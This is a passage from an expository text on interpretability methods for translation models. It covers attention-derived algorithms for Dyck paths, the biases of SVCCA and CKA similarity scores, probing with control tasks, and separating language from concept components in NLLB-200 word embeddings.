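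In all three cases, the researchers used the map to select examples, by length or by a score they had computed separately. This use is modest but safe, because a distorted layout does not affect selection by score. The evidence for the findings came from calculations on individual examples, not from the shape of the map. Li and colleagues describe the findings as starting points for research and do not say how many examples they are based on.

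### An algorithm suggested by attention plots

In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) studied a small encoder-decoder on a problem from combinatorics, using pictures to form a hypothesis and then proving a theorem. A Dyck path is a sequence with equal numbers of upward steps (1) and downward steps (0) that never goes below its starting level. For example, 110100 is a Dyck path whose levels after each step are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The zeta map is a known rule that turns every Dyck path into another one, and no two paths give the same result.

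Large Transformers learned the rule with more than 99% accuracy. Huang and colleagues then trained the smallest version they could, with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one attention head in each attention step. It had 339,716 parameters and learned from paths of 26 steps, of which there are 742,900. Its accuracy was still perfect or nearly perfect.

Grids of cross-attention weights, with output steps plotted against input positions, showed three patterns in many examples. At the first output step, the decoder attended to input positions at the highest levels. It gave little or no weight to upward steps. At later output steps, its attention often moved from one downward step to the next, which formed triangles in the grids.

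They based a procedure on these patterns and called it the scaffolding map. It starts at the highest peaks, where an upward step is directly followed by a downward one, and copies the steps there from right to left. One marker then moves right from each peak along the downward steps, and another moves left along the upward steps. The procedure goes down one level at a time and copies the steps under the markers, together with any new peaks, again from right to left. A marker disappears when the direction of the path changes.

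For 110100, the peaks are at positions 2 and 4, so the output begins with 11. The markers are then at positions 5, 3 and 1, which adds 001. Only the marker at position 5 can continue. It moves to position 6 and adds a final 0. The result is 110010, which matches the zeta map under the reversed convention used in the training data.

High attention weights do not prove that a model uses the information, so Huang and colleagues went beyond the plots and blocked all cross-attention to upward steps. Accuracy hardly fell, which confirms that the decoder does not need direct access to those positions. Their probes predicted the level of each position from the encoder's hidden states with 84% accuracy. That figure would be more informative next to a baseline, because position alone narrows down the level. After an odd number of steps, the level must be odd.

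Finally, Huang and colleagues proved that the scaffolding map always gives the same result as the zeta map, up to the reversal. The proof covers paths of every length, although the model had seen only one length. It shows that the algorithm is correct but not that the model follows it, and the researchers believe that the model follows only a "fuzzy" version. They add that the same small design may learn different solutions when trained from different random weights. The written algorithm also copies upward steps, which the decoder hardly attends to, so the researchers must have supplied part of it themselves.

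## Similarity scores and probes across layers

Similarity scores and probes let researchers follow a representation through a model without drawing a map. A similarity score is a single number that compares two layers, or two languages in the same layer. A probe tests whether the hidden states encode a particular property, such as each word's part of speech. Both methods use the full vectors and give values that researchers can plot layer by layer.

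To compare layers, a researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through the model and stacks each layer's vectors into a matrix, which in NLLB-200 has $n$ rows and 1,024 columns. The two most common scores, SVCCA and CKA, compare how the inputs relate to one another in each matrix, so they do not change when a layer only rotates all the vectors, unlike the cosine similarity between a vector and its successor in the next layer.

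### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) developed singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) for image networks. It takes two matrices $X$ and $Y$ whose rows represent the same inputs in the same order.

1. Subtract the mean from each column.
2. Find the principal components of each matrix and keep enough of them to cover 99% of its variance. Raghu and colleagues regard the rest as mostly noise.
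3. Find one weighted sum of the remaining columns of $X$ and one of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. This correlation is $\rho_1$.
4. Find the next-best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeat until the smaller matrix has no directions left.
5. Average the correlations.

If the smaller matrix has $m$ directions left after step 2, the score is

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i$$

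The directions that SVCCA finds can matter to the network's output. Raghu and colleagues kept only the top 25 SVCCA directions of a 512-unit layer in an image classifier and obtained nearly the same accuracy without further training.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as an alternative. After subtracting the column means, its linear version is

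$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is equivalent to listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each layer and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is therefore high if inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

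Suppose four sentences have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is zero, and $X^{T}X$ has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt 8$. For a rotated copy of these vectors, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is $\sqrt 8\times\sqrt 8$, so the score is 1. If the next layer keeps only the first coordinate, the four sentences become 1, −1, 0 and 0, which makes the last two identical. The numerator is then 4 and the denominator is $\sqrt 8\times 2$, so the score is 0.71.

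SVCCA and CKA respond differently to other changes in the same example:

| Change to the layer | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate all vectors | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate the first coordinate | 1 | 0.95 |
| Triple the first coordinate | 1 | 0.78 |
| Delete the second coordinate | 1 | 0.71 |

SVCCA does not detect the deletion because it averages over the directions of the smaller layer, and the one remaining direction matches perfectly. CKA falls after the deletion, but it also falls when a coordinate grows and no information is lost. If the first coordinate grows tenfold, CKA is again about 0.71. A coordinate with high variance can therefore dominate CKA even after centering.

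Kornblith and colleagues compared the scores on ten copies of an image network, each trained from different random starting weights. They checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the layer at the same depth. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. With two versions of SVCCA, the rates were 9.9% and 15.1%, hardly better than guessing among about ten layers. But all the scores did clearly better than chance on Transformer encoders, so the failure on image networks is no reason to dismiss SVCCA results from translation models.

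A similarity score can also reveal layers that do little. In a very deep version of the image network, CKA showed that more than half the layers closely resembled the last one. Kornblith and colleagues then trained a classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped rising before the halfway point of the network.

### Inflated and depressed scores

Similarity scores need a baseline, because unrelated data can produce high values. If two layers each have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, canonical correlation without step 2 can match them perfectly. With 500 sentences and 1,024 dimensions, two unrelated layers would score 1. Discarding minor components reduces the problem but does not remove it. For unrelated data with $n$ inputs and $k$ directions left in each matrix, the average squared correlation is roughly $k/n$. With 3,000 sentences, that is 0.1 for 300 directions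 and 0.2 for 600, so the chance level can differ between layers that keep different numbers of directions.

CKA has a similar bias. For two matrices of independent random numbers with $d$ columns each, the formula above gives approximately

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 columns, the result is 0.91 for 100 sentences and 0.25 for 3,000. Hidden states usually vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the inflation. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the ratio of features to samples as a known source of spurious similarity in CKA.

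*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version of CKA, usually called unbiased CKA, that is close to zero when two representations agree no more than by chance. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning one whose average over many samples equals the true value. The correction makes the separate terms of the fraction unbiased, but their ratio can still be biased, so the name is slightly misleading. They propose a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator.

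The number of units also affects similarity scores. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular CKA estimator has a bias that grows with the number of dimensions a representation effectively uses, and it offers a correction for small samples of both inputs and neurons. The correction for neurons is most important in brain recordings, which cover only some of the cells, and less important for NLLB-200, where researchers have all 1,024 coordinates.

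Scores can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can reduce CKA to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the clean representation uses and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that duplicated, redundant or unequally scaled features change linear CKA, as in the table above.

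A simple check for either score is to shuffle the rows of one matrix and compute the score again. Shuffling destroys the match between inputs but leaves everything else the same, so the new score estimates the chance level for that layer.

### One translation model, 103 languages

Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, used SVCCA to study a Transformer that translated between English and 102 other languages. The model had 375 million parameters and was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs, with about ten thousand to a billion pairs per language. A tag at the start of the source sentence specified the target language.

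Their test set contained nearly 3,000 sentences in all the languages. In every layer, they averaged the token vectors of each sentence and calculated SVCCA scores between languages, with parallel sentences in matching rows. For translation into English alone, this gave more than 5,000 language pairs per layer. They plotted the distribution of the scores in each layer and analyzed translation into and out of English separately.

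When the model translated into English, its vectors for different source languages became more similar toward the top of the encoder. They remained far from identical, and Kudugunta and colleagues take this as a sign that languages share only part of the space. A constant difference between two languages' vectors does not lower their SVCCA score, so the imperfect scores must have another cause. For example, one language's vectors may represent differences between sentences that the other's do not.

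Languages from the same family had higher similarity scores, especially close relatives. Kudugunta and colleagues displayed the scores on a map, but lists of nearest neighbors also show the pattern. At the embeddings, the closest languages to Yiddish were Lao, German, Thai, Hmong and Korean. At the top of the encoder, they were German, Norwegian, Danish, Portuguese and Macedonian. Serbian and Croatian were each other's closest neighbors even at the embeddings, although they shared no word fragments because Serbian was in Cyrillic script and Croatian in Roman.

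Some languages clustered near languages they are not known to be related to. Basque has no known relatives, but its closest neighbors at the top of the encoder were Portuguese, Spanish, Galician and Italian. Sinhala, which is related to Hindi, moved from the Indo-Aryan group to the Dravidian one, next to Tamil. Both Sinhala and Tamil are spoken in Sri Lanka, so the cause could be centuries of contact or similar topics in the training texts. Using a parallel test set controls for topic during testing but not during training.

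The scores also corresponded to changes in translation quality. Kudugunta and colleagues trained the model further on one language pair at a time and compared each language's encoder states before and after. Languages whose states changed more also lost more BLEU points. The states changed little for languages with a lot of training data and for close relatives of the language used in the extra training. This is good evidence that SVCCA captures something relevant to translation, whatever its chance level.

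When the model translated out of English, its representations of the same English sentence became less similar toward the top of the encoder, depending on the target language. Some divergence was unavoidable because the inputs differed in their target-language tag. When Kudugunta and colleagues compared individual tokens instead of sentence averages, the representations still diverged in the lower layers but not in the top layer. They suspect that the token method caused the lack of divergence there.

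### Why two decoder studies disagree

Kudugunta and colleagues found that English representations in the decoder diverged by source language as the decoder took in more source information. The 2019 map by Escolano and colleagues suggested the opposite, because translations seemed to be closest together in the upper decoder layers.

One possible explanation is the difference in architecture. Escolano and colleagues used a separate encoder for each language, so a decoder had to overcome the differences between the encoders' outputs to produce the same sentence from any source language. Kudugunta and colleagues used one encoder for all languages, which had already made their representations more similar, so the decoder had smaller differences to remove.

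But the methods could produce the contrast even within a single model. Suppose the English states for French and Spanish sources match perfectly in 10 directions that hold 90% of the variance and are unrelated in the 90 directions that hold the rest. With a very large sample, SVCCA gives each direction equal weight and averages 0.1, while linear CKA gives high-variance directions more weight and exceeds 0.99. Matching sentences are only about a third as far apart as unrelated ones, so a map based on distance would probably draw them together. Upper decoder layers could therefore bring translations closer in most respects while small differences between source languages lower the SVCCA score.

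The architectural explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies differ in too many other ways, including the number of languages and the training method. A fair test would calculate both scores and the full distances in both models, using the same output text for every source language.

### Transfer to the target language within the encoder

Some earlier researchers used t-SNE maps to argue that a multilingual encoder removes the source language and leaves only meaning, while others used SVCCA to argue that it groups sentences by target language. In *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024) tried to reconcile the two views by comparing real translations with what they call identity pairs, in which a sentence is "translated" into its own language.

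Qu and colleagues' models were never trained on identity pairs, such as German to German, but handled them well. On European Parliament debates, German to German scored 61.04 BLEU, compared with 36.63 for English to German. Qu and colleagues therefore treat the hidden states for German to German as a good approximation of how the model represents German.

They compared these states with three alternatives, all for sentences with the same meaning. With English and German as the example, the comparisons are:

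- English to German, which changes only the source language
- German to English, which changes only the target language
- English to English, which changes both

In a six-layer encoder, similarity rose steadily across layers when the target language was the same and the source languages differed. By layers 5 and 6, the target language was the main influence. Sharing only the source language raised similarity little, and in some layers the scores were no higher than when both languages differed. Encoders with 8 and 10 layers showed the same trends, with even higher final scores for a shared target.

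Qu and colleagues conclude that the encoder moves a sentence toward the target language, where sentences with the same meaning come together. A t-SNE map of sentences from many languages translated into English can therefore look independent of language because they all have the same target. The representations for language pairs absent from training overlapped near those for translation into English, which could explain why such translations are worse. Two changes to the model and its training that strengthened the separation by target language also improved these translations. This supports the explanation, but the changes may have helped for other reasons.

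These results don't apply directly to NLLB-200 because the models in both SVCCA studies receive the target-language tag in the encoder. In NLLB-200, that tag goes to the decoder, so the encoder produces the same hidden states for an English sentence whether the output will be French or German.

Qu and colleagues compared the decoder's states for sentences in the same target language that had very different meanings. The states' similarity remained high, and in the upper layers it increasingly exceeded the similarity in a comparison meant to isolate meaning. Qu and colleagues infer that these layers specialize in the target language. But they score individual sentences rather than a whole test set, so a direction common to all the decoder's states might contribute to the high values.

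### How the training task affects what layers keep

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared three training tasks using the same data, six-layer architecture and initial weights. One model translated from English, and they examined its encoder. Another predicted the next word from the preceding ones. The third filled in masked words, as BERT does.

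They measured how much each hidden state reveals about the token at its position. For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they sorted 5 million hidden states into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between cluster $c$ and token $t$:

$$I(C;T)=\sum_{c,t}p(c,t)\log_2\frac{p(c,t)}{p(c)\,p(t)}$$

If each of four equally common words always falls into its own cluster, the cluster identifies the word, which is 2 bits of information. If the words share two clusters in pairs, the cluster provides only 1 bit of information about the word.

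In the next-word model, information about the current token fell sharply toward the top, because the top layer has to predict the next word instead. It fell much less in the translation encoder, because the decoder depends on information about the source sentence. In the masked-word model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model reconstructs the token.

A second measurement supported this account. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues took 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of words that the model might confuse with it, such as "are" and "was" for "is". They counted how many of an occurrence's nearest neighbors were the same word. The curves closely resembled those for mutual information. The translation encoder also kept information about position in the sentence better than the next-word model did.

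Voita and colleagues compared whole layers using a variant of SVCCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original representation. Changing the training task altered the representations much more than changing the random initial weights did. The translation and masked-word models were more similar to each other than to the next-word model. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the representation less than the previous layer did, but the other two models showed no steady decline.

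Voita and colleagues also prevented other tokens from attending to a chosen token in one layer and measured how much those tokens changed. In the first layer of the translation encoder, rare words had an extreme influence. The effect disappeared when they randomly replaced 10% of the input tokens during training, so they think it was probably overfitting rather than a necessary part of translation.

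Findings from a translation encoder may therefore not hold for a language model of the same design, even if both learned from the same sentences.

### Probes

A similarity score can show that a layer changed but not which property changed. In the simplest case, a probe predicts a label $y$ from a hidden state $h$ with one matrix and a softmax:

$$p(y\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The researcher trains a separate probe on each layer and compares the probes' accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the information is available in a layer, but not that the decoder uses it.

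Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, probed six-layer encoders that translated from English into seven languages. Their probe was a small decoder layer with one attention head and a feed-forward step, which made it more complex than the formula above. It labeled parts of speech, grammatical phrases, names, and the semantic category of each word, and had to learn how many labels to produce.

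For the English-German model, the results for two of the tasks were as follows. Labeling precision and the share of outputs with the wrong length are both in percent:

| Encoder layer | Part of speech | Wrong length | Semantic category | Wrong length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.1 | 8.2 | 84.1 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 93.1 | 4.6 | 85.3 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 93.2 | 4.5 | 85.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 92.3 | 8.6 | 84.8 | 11.5 |
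| 5 | 90.9 | 13.7 | 85.9 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 87.8 | 24.1 | 85.7 | 10.8 |

Raganato and Tiedemann conclude that lower layers contain more syntax and higher layers more semantics, but the semantic results differ by less than two percentage points across the six layers. Part-of-speech precision falls more clearly, but length errors rise at the same time, and a missing or extra label can shift all the labels after it. The part-of-speech sentences averaged 21.2 words, compared with 6.4 in the semantic test, so the longer sentences may have made the upper layers look worse at syntax than they were.

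Other evidence casts doubt on a general loss of syntax. Voita and colleagues cite experiments by Blevins and colleagues on recurrent networks, in which probes for grammatical phrases kept improving up to the top layer of a translation encoder but improved and then declined in a language model. The networks and probes differ from those of Raganato and Tiedemann, so the studies do not directly contradict each other, but they show that a decline at the top is not inevitable.

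### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task from its own training examples. For instance, it could identify the word "the" from the hidden state and memorize that "the" is an article. Its accuracy would then show that the layer preserves word identity, not that the model represents parts of speech.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. A control task for 17 parts of speech gives each word in the vocabulary one of 17 random labels and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might get label 4 and "table" label 11. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorize them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

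$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a complex probe scores 93% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a simpler one scores 91% and 60%. The simpler probe gives better evidence about the hidden states, despite its lower accuracy, because it has much less capacity to memorize.

Raganato and Tiedemann's results came out before this proposal and include no control task. Their probe had its own attention and feed-forward steps, so it may have learned much of the labeling itself. Their study also shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation. They built grammatical trees from the encoder's attention weights, and the best attention head got 38.9% of the links right. Random weights got about 10%, but linking each word to its neighbor in a fixed direction got 35.1%.

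Selectivity may rise in higher layers because control accuracy falls, even if those layers contain no more grammatical information than lower ones. A probe can memorize random labels more easily when the hidden states identify each word clearly, and in the translation encoder of Voita and colleagues, information about word identity declined somewhat toward the top. Plotting task accuracy and control accuracy separately shows which one changed.

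## Separating language from meaning in a multilingual encoder

In a multilingual encoder, two hidden states can lie close together because their inputs share a meaning or because they share a language, and a map alone often can't show which. Mathewson tried to separate the two influences in NLLB-200 by choosing inputs in which every concept occurs in every language. His study is a single-author preprint, and the results below come from the version dated November 4, 2026, unless stated otherwise.

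The inputs are words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water", "dog" and "night", in 135 languages. The concepts come from a list by the linguist Morris Swadesh, who chose words that languages rarely borrow from one another. One vector per concept and language gives 13,635 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, taken from the last encoder layer except in the comparison of layers.

### A concept part and a language part

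Mathewson treats each vector as a sum of four terms:

$$e_{c,\ell}=\bar e+\mu_c+\lambda_\ell+\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$$

Here $\bar e$ is the grand mean, the average of all the vectors. The concept part $\mu_c$ is the same in every language, and the language part $\lambda_\ell$ is the same for every concept. The remainder $\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$ is what these terms leave unexplained. To estimate the concept part of "water", he averages its vectors over all languages and subtracts the grand mean. To estimate a language part, he averages that language's vectors over all concepts and again subtracts the grand mean.

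Suppose "water" and "dog" have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one language and (1, 5) and (−1, 5) in another. In the second language, "water" has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with "dog" but only 0.20 with the first language's "water". The mean vectors of the two languages are (0, 0) and (0, 5). Subtracting each language's mean from its vectors leaves (1, 0) for "water" and (−1, 0) for "dog" in both languages.

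Centering by language also changes what a PCA map shows. In the example, the grand mean is (0, 2.5), and the language parts account for 25 of the 29 units of squared distance from it, or 86%. The first axis of the map would therefore separate the languages. After centering, only the difference between water and dog remains.

Real languages do not match this well. If the second "dog" were at (−1, 6), the second language's centered vectors would be (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), each half a unit from the matching vector in the first language. Subtracting a mean can't remove this gap, which is part of the remainder.

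The method predates the study. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) and *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) both start from the hypothesis that a sentence vector is the sum of a language-specific component and a neutral one. The 2020 paper reasons that frequent function words stand out in a language's mean vector, while most of the meaning varies between sentences and averages out. Work on multilingual search, such as *SHIFT* (2026), still uses the method as a baseline, partly because it needs no training.

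Mathewson also draws a PCA map of the concepts in 19 language families, where the points group by topic rather than by family. According to the InterpretCognates project's interactive website, *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, the axes for its version of this map come from the concept averages over all languages. These axes can hide differences between languages. In the example, the concept averages are (1, 2.5) and (−1, 2.5), which differ only in the first coordinate, so a map along that coordinate would put both languages in the same place, although they are 5 units apart.

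### The ratio and its baseline

To measure how strongly vectors group by concept, Mathewson divides one average cosine distance by another:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{mean distance between the averages of different concepts}}{\text{mean distance between words for the same concept}}$$

The numerator compares the average vectors for every pair of concepts, such as "water" and "dog". The denominator compares the words for each concept in every pair of languages, then averages over the concepts. A higher ratio means that concepts form more distinct groups.

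The baseline shuffles the concept labels within each language, so that the Japanese word for "dog" might be labeled "water". The centered vectors then give a ratio of 1.01. This value follows from the centering, which makes the 101 concept averages add up to zero. If those averages have similar lengths, their average cosine similarity is −1/100 and their average distance is 1.01, while the average distance between randomly matched words is about 1.

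For words without context, the ratio of the distance between concepts to the distance between translations is 1.15 before centering and 2.46 after it. With the real labels, the concept averages still add up to zero after centering, so the numerator stays at about 1.01 whatever the model has learned. The published figures are consistent with this, since the mean distance between translations after centering is 0.411, and 0.411 × 2.46 is 1.01. The centered ratio therefore measures only how close translations are once the language means are removed.

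Mathewson describes the uncentered ratio of 1.15 as only slightly above the baseline, but the baseline comes from centered vectors. Uncentered vectors share a component. With shuffled labels, each concept average would combine 135 unrelated words and consist mostly of that component, so the averages would nearly coincide and the ratio would probably fall far below 1. The original vectors may therefore group by concept more than the comparison suggests.

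Part of the gain from centering comes from moving the origin, not from removing differences between languages. When Mathewson subtracted only the grand mean, the ratio rose to 1.76. Moving the origin therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the total 2.14-fold gain, and removing the differences between language means accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The ratio rose even more, from 1.15 to 2.60, when he compared only languages with different scripts, so shared spelling does not explain the gain.

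### How the choice of inputs affects the result

The table compares words on their own with the same words in Mathewson's English carrier sentence ("I saw a {word} near the river."):

| | Word alone | Word in English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from concept parts | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Variance from language parts | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Variance from the remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |
| Ratio before centering | 1.15 | 2.25 |
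| Ratio after centering | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| Mean similarity between translations | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Even after a correction for anisotropy, the English sentence raises the similarities in the last row, partly because a Yoruba word and a Korean word become more alike when the same words surround them. The ranking of concepts by similarity changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between the conditions.

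The small language share in the English sentence is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary text, where the surrounding words are in the same language as the target word. Isolated words avoid this problem but are unusual inputs for a translation model. In both conditions, the language tag at the start of the input may also contribute to the language part.

An earlier version of the preprint, from March 2026, emphasized the result for words in the carrier sentence, where centering improved the ratio by a factor of only 1.19. That version described the sentence as translated into each language, but the November version makes clear that it stays in English. InterpretCognates had predicted that centering would improve the ratio by a factor of at least two. It does so only for words encoded without the sentence, and the March version had warned that the vectors for these words might mostly reflect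 position and the start of the input.

The choice of words also affects the measured similarity. In a subset of 39 languages, 60 modern words such as "telephone" and "coffee" had a mean similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the basic concepts. These words are often loanwords, and their spellings were twice as similar across languages as those of the basic concepts. A list of international words would therefore make the encoder look better at matching meanings than it is.

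Mathewson then compared 52 concrete nouns from the basic list with 60 other nouns, such as "hammer" and "basket", whose spellings differed about as much across languages. The basic nouns were still more similar across languages (0.83 compared with 0.78). But they also split into fewer tokens (an average of 1.73 compared with 2.21), and once he accounted for this, being on the basic list made no significant difference. Shorter words may be easier for the encoder, or averaging over several tokens may blur the representations of longer ones.

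The choice of words can also affect individual results. Of the 101 concepts, "louse" had the lowest similarity, at 0.12, and "night" the highest, at 0.91. Mathewson suggests that "louse" is too rare in modern web text for the model to have learned it well. The English entries "bark", "lie" and "fly" each have several meanings, so their translations may not all express the same concept.

### Why two measures select different layers

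Mathewson repeated the measurements at every encoder layer, numbered 0 to 11, for the 39-language subset, using the English sentence. The mean similarity between translations rises from 0.35 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.86 at layer 10, then falls to 0.80 at layer 11. The centered ratio, however, is highest at layer 11, where it reaches 4.01, up from 3.89 at layer 10.

The distances before centering help explain the disagreement:

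| | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between concept averages | 0.462 | 0.680 | +47.1% |
| Distance between translations | 0.136 | 0.198 | +45.5% |
| Ratio of the two | 3.40 | 3.43 | +1% |

Mean similarity depends only on the distance between translations, so it falls when they move apart. But different concepts move apart by about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two distances hardly changes. Between layers 6 and 10, by contrast, the distance between concepts stayed almost constant, at 0.466 and 0.462, while the distance between translations fell from 0.240 to 0.136, so translations became easier to tell apart from other words.

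The centered ratios of 3.89 and 4.01 cannot be computed from the table, because centering changes both distances. The numerator after centering is about 1.01, so the average distance between translations is about 0.260 at layer 10 and 0.252 at layer 11. Translations are therefore slightly closer in the last layer after centering. The drop in mean similarity seems to occur mainly because the component shared by all the vectors, including those of unrelated words, becomes smaller.

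This undermines the 2019 rule that the layer with the tightest grouping of translations carries the most meaning. Translations are as distinct from other concepts in the last layer as in layer 10, but the rule, applied to mean similarity, selects layer 10 and implies that the last layer loses meaning. The centered ratio is a better guide, but its 3% rise is probably too small to show that layer 11 carries more meaning. The two layers seem about equally good at matching words by concept.

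Mathewson attributes the wider spacing at layer 11 to the feed-forward step and the final layer normalization, which he thinks prepare the vectors for cross-attention. If the normalization is responsible, the wider spacing is little evidence about the layer's own computation. Applying the same normalization to the layer-10 vectors before measuring them would help determine whether it is.

Mathewson also found that the drop in similarity depends on the type of word. Nouns such as "rain", "tree" and "dog" reached their highest similarity, about 0.95, at layer 11, while similarity fell by 0.15 for pronouns and 0.09 for verbs. He suggests that the last layer unpacks grammatical features of the target language. But the NLLB-200 encoder does not receive the target-language tag, so these features can't be specific to the output language. The sentence may also contribute to the result because, of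 these word types, only nouns fit into "I saw a ... near the river".

The steep rise in the early layers also calls for caution. Each layer can mix more of the identical English context into the foreign word's representation, which raises the similarity even if the layer adds nothing new about the word itself. Centering removes much of this shared context, so the rise in the centered ratio is better evidence. Repeating the layer comparison with isolated words would remove the English context altogether.

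Similarity between languages also drops near the end of other models. In *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), it rose toward the later layers of multilingual language models and fell at the last one. The paper relates the fall to the models switching into the output language near the end of the network. That explanation suits a language model, which has to predict words in a particular language, but not the NLLB-200 encoder. The paper also found high similarity in earlier layers when the tokenizer gave each language a larger share of the vocabulary, so the best layer can also depend on tokenization.

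*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used a different measure on separately trained monolingual models. It aligned their vectors with a Procrustes rotation and counted how often the nearest vector was the correct translation. The rate was highest in layers 6 to 8 of 12, reaching 98.1% from English to French and 92.2% from English to Arabic. Since a rotation matched most translations between models that never learned a common space, a similar arrangement of concepts is not evidence that a model processes languages together. The peak came earlier than in NLLB-200, but this may be due to the different models rather than the different measure.

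### What the language part contains

The language-specific part of a representation contains grammatical information as well as the language's identity. *Cross-neutralising* (2020) examined multilingual BERT with probes for typological properties, such as how a language forms yes-or-no questions. Subtracting a language's mean from its own representations reduced the probes' accuracy to chance. Subtracting it from other languages' representations mainly affected languages that shared its value for the property. Centering can therefore remove grammatical information that a researcher may want to keep.

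In NLLB-200, the language parts for isolated words vary along fewer directions than the concept parts. Mathewson measures this with the participation ratio, which is calculated from the variances $v_i$ along the principal components:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

If all the variance is spread evenly over 10 directions, the participation ratio is 10. The ratio is 13.3 for the language parts and 38.7 for the concept parts. It gives little weight to directions with low variance, so more than 13 directions may contain language information.

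A mathematical result shows that many languages can fit into a small space. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, construct an ideal space in which each vector is a concept vector joined end to end with a language vector. Every word must be closer to its translations than to any other concept in any language. If $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the similarity between different concepts and $r$ is the length of the language vectors relative to the concept vectors, their construction requires any two language vectors to satisfy

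$$\cos(u_\ell,u_m)>1-\frac{1-\gamma}{r^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.8$ and $r=1$, the language vectors must have a similarity above 0.8, so they can't differ much. The number of extra dimensions grows logarithmically with the number of languages, and about 30 are enough for 7,000 languages. The proof shows that such a space can exist but doesn't show that training produces it. In their own small experiments, Bafna and colleagues still found that adding languages made the spaces worse, depending on the training conditions.

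The language part is also related to the history of languages, though more weakly than Mathewson predicted. He expected distances between languages in the encoder to have a correlation above 0.3 with how different their words sound, but the correlation was 0.13 for words in the English sentence and 0.24 for words alone. Among closely related languages, it was 0.65 in the English sentence. Across unrelated families it was close to zero, probably because nearly all such pairs have the maximum difference in sound.

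*It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) removes language information with a linear probe instead of by subtracting a mean. It trains the probe to identify the language, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats the process. This splits each vector into a component that predicts the language and one that does not. Unlike centering, which shifts each language by its own vector and keeps all directions, this method deletes the same directions for every language, along with any meaning they contain.

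Language information can be hard to remove completely. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied four decoder-only models using mathematics problems in 11 languages. They estimated language directions from the means of the languages or from the differences between translations, then deleted these directions from the hidden states. New probes could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time.

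They estimated the directions from one collection of problems and trained the probes on another, so small differences between the language means may have survived. They also used a different correction from Mathewson's. Still, their result suggests that centered vectors may retain information about language. In NLLB-200, the remainder accounts for about 30% of the variance and depends on both the concept and the language. A linear probe would be a poor test of the centered vectors, because centering gives every language the same average. A more flexible probe could find differences in how the vectors spread around that average.

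### What the concept part contains

Mathewson checked the concept parts against a database of concepts that some languages express with the same word, such as "bark" and "skin". Pairs that share a word in at least three language families had an average similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for pairs that never share one. The difference remained when he left out languages that use the same word for both concepts, so the encoder seems to place related meanings near each other even in languages that distinguish them. This is stronger support for a shared concept space than a map of 101 labeled points, because the database was not used to calculate the vectors.

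A second test shows why a high score needs a control. If "man" and "woman" differ in the same way in every language, subtracting one vector from the other should give a similar direction in each. Across 22 pairs of concepts, the average similarity between each language's direction and the overall direction was 0.84. But unrelated pairs, such as "tree" and "red", scored 0.86, slightly more than 0.82 for related pairs.

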